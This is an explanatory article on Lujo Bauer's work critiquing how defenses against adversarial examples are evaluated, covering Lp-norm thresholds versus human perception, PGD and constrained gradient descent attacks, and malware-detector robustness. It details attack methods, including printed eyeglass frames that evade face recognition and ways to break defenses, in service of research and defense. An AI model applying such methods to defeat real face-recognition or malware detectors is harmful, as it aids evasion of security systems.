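# Lujo Bauer's critiques of how adversarial machine-learning defenses are evaluated

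## How a defense against adversarial examples is tested

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them but a person would not. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and they usually test a defense by attacking it and counting how often the model still answers correctly. Lujo Bauer, a computer-security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has co-written several papers arguing that these tests often measure the wrong thing or measure it badly. His co-authors Mahmood Sharif, Weiran Lin and Keane Lucas led most of the papers.

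*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "evasion attacks" for procedures that search for adversarial examples against a trained model. It dates early instances to 1988, in work by the computer scientists Kearns and Li, and to 2004, in work on spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks.

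### The definition and the size of a change

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, state the usual definition. Let F be a classifier, x an unaltered input whose correct class is c, and x̂ a changed version of x. Then x̂ is an adversarial example if

F(x) = c, F(x̂) ≠ c, and D(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

Under this formula, the classifier labels the original image correctly and the changed version incorrectly, and the distance D between them is at most a threshold ε. The distance condition replaces a person's judgment of whether the two images show the same thing, on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter what an image shows.

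D is nearly always an Lp-norm of the difference between the two inputs:

‖x − x̂‖p = (Σ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

If an attacker changes a gray image of four pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by (0.1, 0, 0, −0.3), the size of the change depends on the norm. L0 counts the changed pixels, so the size is 2. L2 is Euclidean length, here √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.316. L∞ is the largest change to any one value, which is 0.3. The norm also determines which changes the attacker can make. Under an L∞ threshold of 0.3, all four pixels can change by up to 0.3, while an L0 threshold of 2 allows the attacker to turn two pixels from black to white but not to change the others.

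A common test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 color photographs in ten categories. The standard threshold for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞, which is about 0.031, or eight steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) also uses this threshold.

Few people in the field think that real attackers respect such limits. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used set of guidelines, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the Lp setting "highly limited". They still defend it as a well-defined exercise, and argue that a model that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. A model that passes an Lp test may still fail against those attackers, so a good result is weak evidence of robustness outside the test.

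### The attacker's knowledge, goal and method

Evaluators also have to state what the attacker knows. They usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and how the defense works, and can compute gradients. Carlini and colleagues take the reasoning from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about it except a replaceable secret such as a key. If a defense draws new random numbers for every input, those numbers can legitimately be kept secret in this way, as long as the attacker knows their distribution.

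Attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong class. The targeted attack is harder, so a model that resists every untargeted attack also resists every targeted one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that, for this reason, papers proposing attacks tend to report targeted results and papers proposing defenses tend to report untargeted ones. Both goals may differ from a real attacker's. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to classify a malicious program as benign and gains nothing when it classifies a benign program as malicious.

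The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the default. It relies on the loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In training, a developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. One step is

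xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where y is the correct class, α the step size and Π the projection, which cuts the total change back to the threshold. Suppose ε is 0.1 in L∞, α is 0.04, and the gradient for the four-pixel image is (2.1, −0.3, 0.8, −1.5). Only the signs count, so the step adds (0.04, −0.04, 0.04, −0.04). If the signs stay the same, a third step would bring every pixel's change to 0.12, and the projection trims it to 0.1. A targeted version steps the other way, lowering the loss for the class the attacker has chosen.

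The same procedure gives the best-known defense, adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization is the attack, a search for the worst permitted change δ to each training image. The outer minimization is ordinary training of the weights θ on the altered images. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights to classify the altered images correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test images correctly under a white-box PGD attack. Sharif and colleagues give a figure of 87.3% for the published network's accuracy on unaltered images.

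### Why robust accuracy is an upper limit

The 46% is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. Papers also report an attack success rate, which is measured only on inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack then makes it misclassify 36 of those, robust accuracy is 54%, while the attack success rate is 36 out of 90, or 40%.

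Some of the 54 surviving images have no adversarial example within the threshold. Others may have one that the attack missed, and the test does not show which. If ten of the survivors are vulnerable, the true robust accuracy is 44%, not the published 54%. Running another attack on the survivors can lower the measured figure but never raise it, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

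A defense's true accuracy may be lower than its measured accuracy under attack, and the size of the gap depends on how well the attack searches. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also acknowledged that PGD could miss isolated points with much higher loss.

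Careless reporting can make a defense look more robust than it is. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, pointed out that many papers run several attacks and report only the most successful one. If two attacks each defeat a different half of the test set, the best single attack leaves robust accuracy at 50%, but an attacker who could choose between them for each image would reduce it to zero. Goodfellow's remedy, attack bundling, takes the worst result for each image before averaging.

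*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a more direct check on the attack itself. The evaluator plants an adversarial example in a copy of the defense that is as close to the original as possible. If the attack cannot find the planted example, its failure against the original defense is little evidence that the defense is robust. Passing the check is less conclusive, since an attack may find the planted example and still miss others.

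Certified defenses come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size will alter the model's answer for a particular input. In randomized smoothing, this guarantee holds with high probability. Vassilev and colleagues note that smoothing reduces accuracy and that formal verification scales poorly to large networks. Most defenses therefore still depend on attacks for evidence that they work.

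### Defenses that looked strong

Defenses have often proved much less robust than their evaluations indicated. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defenses without certificates from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which mislead an attack so that the defense looks robust although adversarial examples still exist. New attacks that stayed within the limits set by each defense's authors partly broke one of the seven and completely broke the other six, whose accuracy fell to between 0% and 9%.

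"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three causes of obfuscated gradients. Some defenses include a processing step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image before classification. The attacker runs the filter as usual but computes the gradient as if the filter's output equaled its input, which is nearly true. Other defenses are random, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages gradients over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Defenses that feed a network's output back into it many times produce gradients that become vanishingly small or extremely large, a problem the attacker avoids with a change of variables. Adversarial training was one of two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients, and its accuracy of 47% was consistent with the original claim.

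Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient obfuscation, such as a single-step attack that outperforms an iterative one, or an attack success rate that stays below 100% when the attacker may change the image without limit. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but later authors treated defenses that showed none of the signs as having passed a test for obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that such a defense's apparent strength can still come from obfuscation.

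By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defense also tested it with an adaptive attack, meaning one they had designed against that particular defense. In 2017 almost no one did. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they picked from leading conferences, using well-known tools. One defense replaced a standard component of the network with a discontinuous one, so that tiny changes to the input made the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the image, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Another paper had reported almost 40% accuracy at an L∞ threshold of 0.5, which should have raised suspicion because a change of that size can turn any image into uniform gray. Tramèr and colleagues blamed the evaluation method, because evaluators reused attacks that had beaten earlier defenses without adapting them to the new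 one.

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues treat these episodes as history and name adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the approaches that have held up. They see measurement as the remaining problem. The field lacks reliable benchmarks, so results from different papers are "routinely incomparable". Researchers who propose a defense should try hard to break it, but this is slow work and many do it poorly. Vassilev and colleagues also ask evaluators to report robustness together with accuracy and other properties, since improving one often worsens another.

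Jung and Szyller also criticize the reliance on averages, since a robust accuracy of 90% does not show which inputs are easiest to attack. They took training images that lay close to a boundary between classes, gave each the label of the runner-up class, trained the model, and then tested whether a small change could restore the original label. With 1% of the training set relabeled this way, the ordinary attack success rate against an adversarially trained network was 36.82%, but the attack restored the original label for 91.10% of the relabeled images that the network had learned under the false label. The second figure shows how much an average can hide, though it does not estimate how the model treats typical inputs, because Jung and Szyller chose and mislabeled images they expected to be fragile.

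### Bauer and the eyeglass frames

Bauer came to these questions from computer security. According to the University of Pittsburgh's profile *Lujo Bauer*, he is a professor of computer science and of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon, and a member of CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute. According to CyLab's review of 2024–2025, he led the committee that screened applicants for security and privacy professorships across the university. He has often written with Michael Reiter, who was then at the University of North Carolina, and with Sharif, Lin and Lucas.

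The first well-known attack by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, described in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), did not use an Lp threshold. They printed colored patterns on paper, attached them to the front of ordinary eyeglass frames, and wore the frames in front of a camera connected to a face-recognition network. The attacker could alter only the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the pixels in the image. The colors there could change by any amount, though the optimization favored smooth patterns and printable colors.

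The paper also explains why small changes were the wrong limit for this attacker. When the authors let the attack alter the whole face digitally, it always succeeded and changed each pixel on the face by only 1.7 on average. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, which would have erased such a nearly invisible change. The visible pattern on the glasses survived this process.

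Three authors tested the frames in person. Dodging, which counts any wrong identity as a success, worked in 80% to 100% of photographs, although one author needed larger frames against one of the two networks. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. Four of six attempts worked in at least 87% of photographs, and the other two worked in about 16%. Bauer passed as the actor John Malkovich in every photograph and as Milla Jovovich in 87.87%, but the Jovovich rate fell to 48.48% when the system accepted only answers above a confidence threshold. All the photographs were taken in a room without outside windows, with the subject at a fixed distance, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the frames would work on a busy street.

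In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the slides for a 2019 summer-school talk, Bauer concluded: "'Attacks' may not be meaningful until we fix context". In his example, glasses that fool a recognizer in 90% of video frames can defeat a laptop's face login, because one success is enough. The same glasses are useless to a protester hiding from surveillance, who can be identified from the remaining 10% of frames. On the same slides, he treated whether an observer notices an attack as something to measure with a user study.

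### Three decisions for the evaluator

Anyone who tests a defense has to decide how large a change the attacker may make, and the usual limit is an Lp threshold. In a 2018 paper, Sharif and colleagues question this choice with user studies of whether people still recognize images within common thresholds.

The evaluator must then choose an attack and define what counts as success. Lin, Lucas, Bauer, Reiter and Sharif proposed a stronger procedure for finding adversarial examples in *Constrained Gradient Descent* (2022). The same five and Neo Eyal addressed the attacker's goal in *Group-based Robustness* (2024), which considers attackers who find only some wrong classes useful.

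If the defense uses randomness, the same image can get different answers on different runs, so the evaluator has to decide whether to attack the defense as it stands or to fix its random seed first. Lucas, Bauer and others discuss this decision in their 2023 paper *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*.

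## Choosing how large a change to allow: Lp-norms against human judgment

In their 2018 paper, Sharif and colleagues examine whether an Lp threshold can stand in for human judgment by asking whether it is a necessary condition for similarity and whether it is a sufficient one. It is necessary if every image that looks like the original lies within the threshold, and sufficient if every image within the threshold looks like the original.

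### Two ways a threshold can fail

Earlier work had shown that a small Lp distance is not necessary for two images to look alike to people. Engstrom and colleagues, among others, had fooled networks by slightly rotating or shifting photographs. Sharif and colleagues give the distances for two such CIFAR-10 images, a dog that the network took for a cat and a horse that it took for a truck, though people still recognize both animals. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers in each image (three per pixel) had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of 1.

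An evaluator who tests only attacks within an Lp-norm threshold never tries such a rotation, and so can report high robust accuracy for a model that a small rotation defeats. Adversarial training within a threshold also leaves out these rotations.

The paper's own contribution is to show that a small distance is not sufficient either. If people see an altered image within the threshold as something else, it is not an adversarial example, and an evaluator who marks the model's new answer as an error may be wrong. The damage can be greater in adversarial training, where the developer gives every altered image its original label. The network may then learn to answer "3" for an image that people now read as a 5. Sharif and colleagues compare this to poisoning the network's training.

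### The user studies

The three studies, one for each norm, had 399 participants in total, recruited online in the United States. (Sharif and colleagues give 299 in the abstract of the workshop version, but the sizes of the three studies add up to 399.) Each participant saw 25 images, chose one of ten labels for each, and rated their confidence from one to five.

Sharif and colleagues compared the labels people gave to images instead of asking them to rate similarity, because two images can be similar in many ways. They divided the participants in each study into three groups. The first saw unaltered images, the second saw adversarial examples meant to mislead only the network, and the third saw images at a comparable distance from the originals, made to mislead both people and the network. All the attacks targeted the adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues had published,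 which were among the most robust at the time.

The L0 study used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. One researcher made the third group's images by hand in a photo editor, checking the network's outputs and trying to change as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784. The automatic attack used to make the second group's images changed 4.90%.

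The other two studies used CIFAR-10 and the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. In the L∞ study, the researchers ran PGD and adjusted the image after every step to lower its SSIM with the original, while keeping it within a distance of 0.1. In the L2 study, they started the attack from an image with low SSIM and held the distance at 6. For the second group, they aimed for high SSIM instead.

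The table gives the share of participants' labels that matched the correct class.

| Norm and dataset | Unaltered images | Adversarial examples | Images made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The CIFAR-10 groups had only 25 to 38 people each, but every drop in the last column was statistically significant. The drop from 91% to 79% in the L∞ study was also significant, so even the adversarial examples meant to look harmless changed some people's answers.

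People who saw the hand-edited digits rated their confidence at 4.19 on average, almost as high as in the other groups, so they were fairly sure they saw a different digit. On CIFAR-10, average confidence in the third group was only about 3, compared with 4.31 and 4.45 for unaltered images. Those pictures seem to have become hard to recognize more often than they came to look convincingly like something else.

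### The size of the thresholds

The CIFAR-10 thresholds were large by later standards. Sharif and colleagues took their L∞ threshold of 0.1 from earlier work. It equals about 25/255, about three times the 8/255 that became common. They found no published upper limit for L2, so they chose 6 and pointed to the second group's 89% as support. Later evaluations on CIFAR-10 usually allow an L2 distance of about 0.5. An L2 distance of 6, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers, changes each one by about 28/255, compared with about 2/255 for a distance of 0.5.

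Sharif and colleagues grant that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, but add that attacks on the network may then fail too. They also say their result does not show that published adversarial examples were perceptible. The result concerns what a threshold permits, and an attack may never produce the worst permitted image. The studies do not show how often an ordinary attack would produce such an image on CIFAR-10, because the researchers steered both sets of altered images, one toward high SSIM and the other toward low.

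Some developers did work at thresholds this large. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, cite the 25/255 result and point to two defenses meant to withstand changes of 32/255 on CIFAR-10. Their own experiments show what can go wrong, using "invariance" examples, which alter what people see but leave the model's answer the same. An ordinary adversarial example does the reverse.

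Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST digit, searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used that image to build the altered one. They counted a success when at least 70% of the people who labeled the result agreed on a new digit. With an L∞ threshold of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded for 37% of images, while one of the researchers, editing by hand, succeeded for 88%.

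They then tested a certified defense, whose developers had proved it would keep the correct answer for at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the automatically altered images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but the original label is no longer correct for many of these images. Undefended networks did better on successful invariance examples than any of the robust models. Even training against L∞ changes smaller than 0.1 made a model more likely to ignore changes that people noticed.

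This result is more likely on MNIST because its digits are simple shapes and a change of 0.4 is close to 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniform gray. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models had become robust to large changes.

### People at smaller thresholds

For photographs, the answer was less clear and depended on the network under attack. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labeled pictures, and showed each one to people for a fifth of a second. Participants chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. When the researchers computed the changes against an ordinary network, people's answers hardly changed. When they used an adversarially trained network and an L2 limit of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched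 the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance.

Gaziv and colleagues call an L2 change of 30 small because two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart. But it is ten times the usual L2 limit of 3 for adversarial training on such images. It is also more than an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows, since changing every value in one of these images by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only about 12. At a distance of 9, the targeted changes worked about 10% of the time.

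The difference between the two kinds of network may also explain the 79% in the 2018 L∞ study, whose examples came from attacking an adversarially trained network. If attacks on robust networks tend to change what people see, a fixed threshold becomes a less suitable test as defenses improve.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for this effect at the standard 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their network reached a then-record 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attack succeeded on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, which three people and the language model GPT-4 then labeled. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, and in 39% of those,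 most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

If people would label all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately estimated, from how robustness grew with model size and data, that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. They conclude that a perfect score is out of reach because the attack makes some images invalid. When they removed the 727 invalid images, their network's score rose to 79.49%.

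This is the most direct evidence that the 2018 concern applies at 8/255, but it rests on three raters, all from the research team. They checked only images the network had misclassified, so removing invalid ones could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 images counted as correct may also have changed in appearance, and those should not count toward the score.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports similar cases informally. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, agreed with the model that an altered image of a house showed a road and an altered image of the sea showed a mountain. Both changes were within 8/255. Two images are little evidence, and Fort was defending his own method. His main point was that a published attack on that method had accidentally exceeded the limit. The code applied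 the 8/255 limit separately in each of up to 20 rounds, so the total change could reach 160/255.

An evaluator could choose a threshold too small for the changes to mislead people, but the test would then cover even fewer of the images that people recognize easily. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust ImageNet models on images far from any natural photograph. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be one half, because exactly one model in each pair can match a given answer, but a model that classified the pictures as people do would have scored well above that.

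The better measure of agreement with people comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a model's robust accuracy and its agreement with people.

### Replacing the Lp-norm

Sharif and colleagues considered several replacements and found a weakness in each. SSIM can be low for images that look alike, as with the rotated horse, which scored 0.36 against its original. It can also be high for images that differ. When they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, the score was 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for the same original with random noise added.

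A separate threshold for each image could exclude the misleading ones, but evaluators would need an automatic way to set it, or a person would have to inspect every image. Combining measures does not easily help either. Requiring an image to pass all of them still excludes a harmless rotation that fails one, while requiring it to pass only one admits every misleading image that the weakest measure allows.

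Tramèr and colleagues later proved that a perfect replacement for Lp-norms would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a developer could correctly label any new image by comparing it with one labeled example of each class and choosing the nearest. The proof does not rule out an imperfect measure that is still better than an Lp-norm.

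Existing measures of this kind compare how a neural network represents two images, and researchers often tune them on human judgments. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested several against people's decisions about which of two pictures was more like a third. A measure built on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, matched people's choices 85.1% of the time, but 0.0% when an attacker could change the third picture by 4/255. After adversarial training of the network, the measure matched people 91.1% of the time without an attack and 71.8% with one. Under attack, it matched them only 20.3% of the time on a second dataset. An evaluator who used such a measure to limit an attack would have to check that the attack was not exploiting the measure itself.

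According to the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), researchers use measures such as SSIM and LPIPS, which is learned, to judge whether people can detect a change, and only sometimes run human studies. Some recent papers report LPIPS scores without claiming that the changes are invisible. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, has an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 at 8/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, and its creators decline to call even the smaller changes imperceptible. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), changes of up to 8/255 gave an average LPIPS distance of 0.067, close to the 0.074 from cropping two pixels and resizing the image.

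People can still recognize an object in an altered image and also notice the change. The 2018 studies measured only recognition, which Sharif and colleagues list as a limitation because someone in disguise at an airport also needs to avoid notice. Detection rates vary widely across studies. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers identified more than 80% of altered images at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), observers identified 27.4% of altered images at a threshold of 8 and 42% at 16.

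The second paper also compared four attacks at the same threshold of 16. Participants were asked to pick the 20 most altered images from a set of 40. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others. All 40 images were altered, so these figures rank the attacks by visibility and do not measure detection. They still show that visibility can differ greatly at the same threshold. Sharif and colleagues had advised researchers to run human studies alongside any formula until someone finds a better one, and such studies are still needed.

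### Malware and language models

Bauer's group has also studied attacks on malware detectors that read a program's raw bytes. The attacker must keep the altered program working, so the limit on changes does not depend on human perception. An Lp-norm would be a poor guide here, because changing one byte can break a program, while a long run of changes may leave its behavior intact. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on malware altered in ways that preserve its behavior.

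According to CPS-VO's project report *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), simple data augmentation did not stop the best attacks. Training on lower-effort versions of an attack usually made the detector more robust to the full version. In the best case, one attack's success rate fell from 90% to 5%. Lucas and colleagues also found that training against some types of attack can protect against others.

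This limit fits the attacker's needs much better than a norm does, but producing many altered programs for training and testing takes a lot of computation. Lucas, Lin and colleagues address this problem in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024). They discuss Greedy-training, a faster method that uses no adversarial examples and had shown some promise in earlier work.

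*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Bauer, also compares automatic measures with human judgment, this time for language models. A model is consistent if it gives answers with the same meaning when asked the same question repeatedly. Researchers usually estimate this by automatically measuring how similar the answers are. Wu and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 100 prompts from three small open models and asked 2,976 people to rate pairs of answers for similarity on a six-point scale.

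They then compared people's ratings with four common measures: BERTScore, BLEU, ROUGE and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). For pairs of answers, the rank correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.75, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Agreement was generally higher on questions about short stories, a standard test set, than on prompts written by real users. For the Llama model, the correlation for USE was 0.91 on the story questions and 0.70 on the users' prompts.

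Wu and colleagues also combined 16 scores based on the model's own logits into a single estimate of how consistent each answer was with the others. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, against 0.81 for USE, and it does not require several answers to the same prompt. The comparison somewhat favors the new estimate, because the researchers fitted it to ratings from the same study, though they tested it on held-out ratings. They conclude that automatic measures are imperfect enough to justify wider use of human evaluation. The prompts and answers were fairly short, so the findings may not hold for longer ones. The cost of user studies limited the sample to 100 prompts, even with almost 3,000 participants.

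## Choosing the attack and what counts as success

After setting a threshold, the evaluator chooses an attack. Ordinary PGD needs a suitable step size, and a poor choice can make a weak defense look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, proposed Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size as it runs, so the user sets only the number of iterations. In their tests, PGD with a fixed step size soon stopped improving, while Auto-PGD continued to lower robust accuracy. The attacker still has to choose a loss, which can change the result considerably.

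### Why the loss matters

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, compared three losses for targeted attacks. The first was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which can fail as an attack loss when a model's logits are very large. The second was the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, which compares logits directly:

CW = (max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ) − Zₜ,

where Zₜ is the logit of the target class t. According to *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the CW loss can also fail when logits are exceptionally large. Croce and Hein addressed this with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), the third loss, which does not change when all the logits grow in proportion.

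CW was the best of the three against six of the seven CIFAR-10 defenses that Lin and colleagues tested, and also on ImageNet. But it lowers only the score of the target class's top rival, so another rival can take the lead and the target may never reach the top. In one failed attack, Lin and colleagues tried to make a network assign a CIFAR-10 image to class 7, but the highest score alternated between classes 8 and 9. They then looked for the same pattern in 512 images at many thresholds. The prediction switched to the same class at least ten times at some threshold for 226 of the images on one defense and 265 on another.

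Their remedy is the minimal-difference (MD) loss:

MD = Σᵢ ReLU(Zᵢ + δ − Zₜ).

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The tiny constant δ (10⁻¹⁵) ensures that a tie does not count as a success. The loss therefore adds up the leads of all classes ahead of the target and ignores those behind it.

Suppose the target's logit is 2.0 and its rivals have logits of 3.0, 2.9 and 0.5. The CW loss is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, and its gradient includes only the first rival. The MD loss is 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9, and its gradient includes the first two. If a step lowers the first rival to 2.8 but raises the second to 3.1, the target falls further behind the top logit. The CW gradient can't predict this because it doesn't include the second rival. The MD loss stays at 0.8 + 1.1 = 1.9, so the MD gradient favors steps that lower both rivals.

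With the MD loss, the prediction switched back and forth significantly less at 203 of 320 thresholds on the first defense and at 309 of 320 on the second. Other researchers have alternated between cross-entropy, CW and DLR during a single attack to avoid relying on one loss. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), this beat Margin Decomposition, a strong earlier attack, on nine of ten robust models. Margin Decomposition is also abbreviated MD but is unrelated to the minimal-difference loss. The largest improvement was 0.47 percentage points of robust accuracy.

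### How constrained gradient descent works

Lin and colleagues also changed how the attack stays within the threshold. PGD ends each step with a projection, or clipping, that its loss does not account for. The gradient may therefore keep pointing toward changes that clipping removes, even when a change in a different direction would succeed within the threshold.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, found separate evidence that clipping at every step wastes information. Using the full gradient instead of only its signs, while still clipping after each step, weakened the attack and raised a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 43.19% with ordinary PGD to 44.54%. They then carried the unclipped change to the image from one step to the next, and clipped it only to compute gradients and produce the final image. Robust accuracy fell to 42.88%, slightly below the result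 for ordinary PGD.

Constrained gradient descent (CGD) also lets the image leave the permitted range during the search, but it adds a penalty for doing so. Each color value x in the original image may end up anywhere between x − ε and x + ε, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. The overrun is how far the current value lies outside this range, and the penalty is the sum of the squared overruns. With an original value of 0.50 and ε = 0.03, the permitted range is 0.47 to 0.53. A current value of 0.58 has an overrun of 0.05 and adds 0.0025 to the penalty. At 0.63, the overrun doubles to 0.10, and the gradient pushing the value back doubles too.

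CGD minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses:

w · MD + (1 − w) · penalty.

The weight w starts at 0.1. Lin and colleagues noticed that the search could get stuck with most values inside the permitted range and a few far outside it, so they added an outer threshold a short distance beyond the range. If any value lies beyond this threshold, the algorithm halves w, which makes the penalty count for more. The distance between the range and the outer threshold halves every 15 iterations.

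The attack has four stages:

1. From a random starting point, it moves every value by ε in the direction that lowers the loss, then clips the result.
2. It continues toward the target class with Adam, a common optimization method that uses the size of the gradient and smooths successive steps. The image may cross the outer threshold.
3. If it does, w falls and the penalty pushes the image back.
4. The outer threshold moves closer to the permitted range, and the image has to follow.

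CGD checks for success in every iteration. It copies the image, rounds the copy to the whole brightness levels that an image file can store, and clips it to the permitted range. The attack succeeds if the network assigns this copy to the target class. Images outside the threshold never count as successes, even though the search passes through them. Lin and colleagues included the rounding because some images found by PGD no longer fooled the network afterward.

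### How much CGD improves on earlier attacks

The tests covered seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at thresholds of 8/255 and 16/255, and two versions of an ImageNet network at 4/255 and 8/255. Every attack ran for 100 iterations. Lin and colleagues used 20 random starting points and one target class per image on CIFAR-10, and five starting points and five targets on ImageNet.

According to the paper's abstract, CGD was 0.9–4.2% more successful than earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and 8.6–13.6% more successful on ImageNet. The detailed results differ slightly, with gains of 1.2–5.1% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and 11.0% and 13.6% on the two ImageNet networks. All these figures are relative increases in the number of adversarial examples found, not percentage-point differences.

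The distinction matters most on ImageNet, where targeted attacks rarely succeeded. In an average set of 50,000 attempts at 8/255, CGD found 46 adversarial examples that Auto-PGD with CW missed, and missed 3 that Auto-PGD found. The net gain of 43 examples is the reported 13.6% gain, but it is less than 0.1% of all attempts. Switching to CGD would therefore barely change this network's measured robustness against targeted attacks.

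CGD also took 11.4–18.8% less time than Auto-PGD. Its advantage over the best Auto-PGD attack with an earlier loss was statistically significant in all 16 combinations of dataset, defense and threshold. Against Auto-PGD with the new MD loss, the advantage was significant in only 11 of the 16, and CGD found 0.3–1.3% more adversarial examples on average. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the loss, which evaluators can use in Auto-PGD without adopting the rest of CGD.

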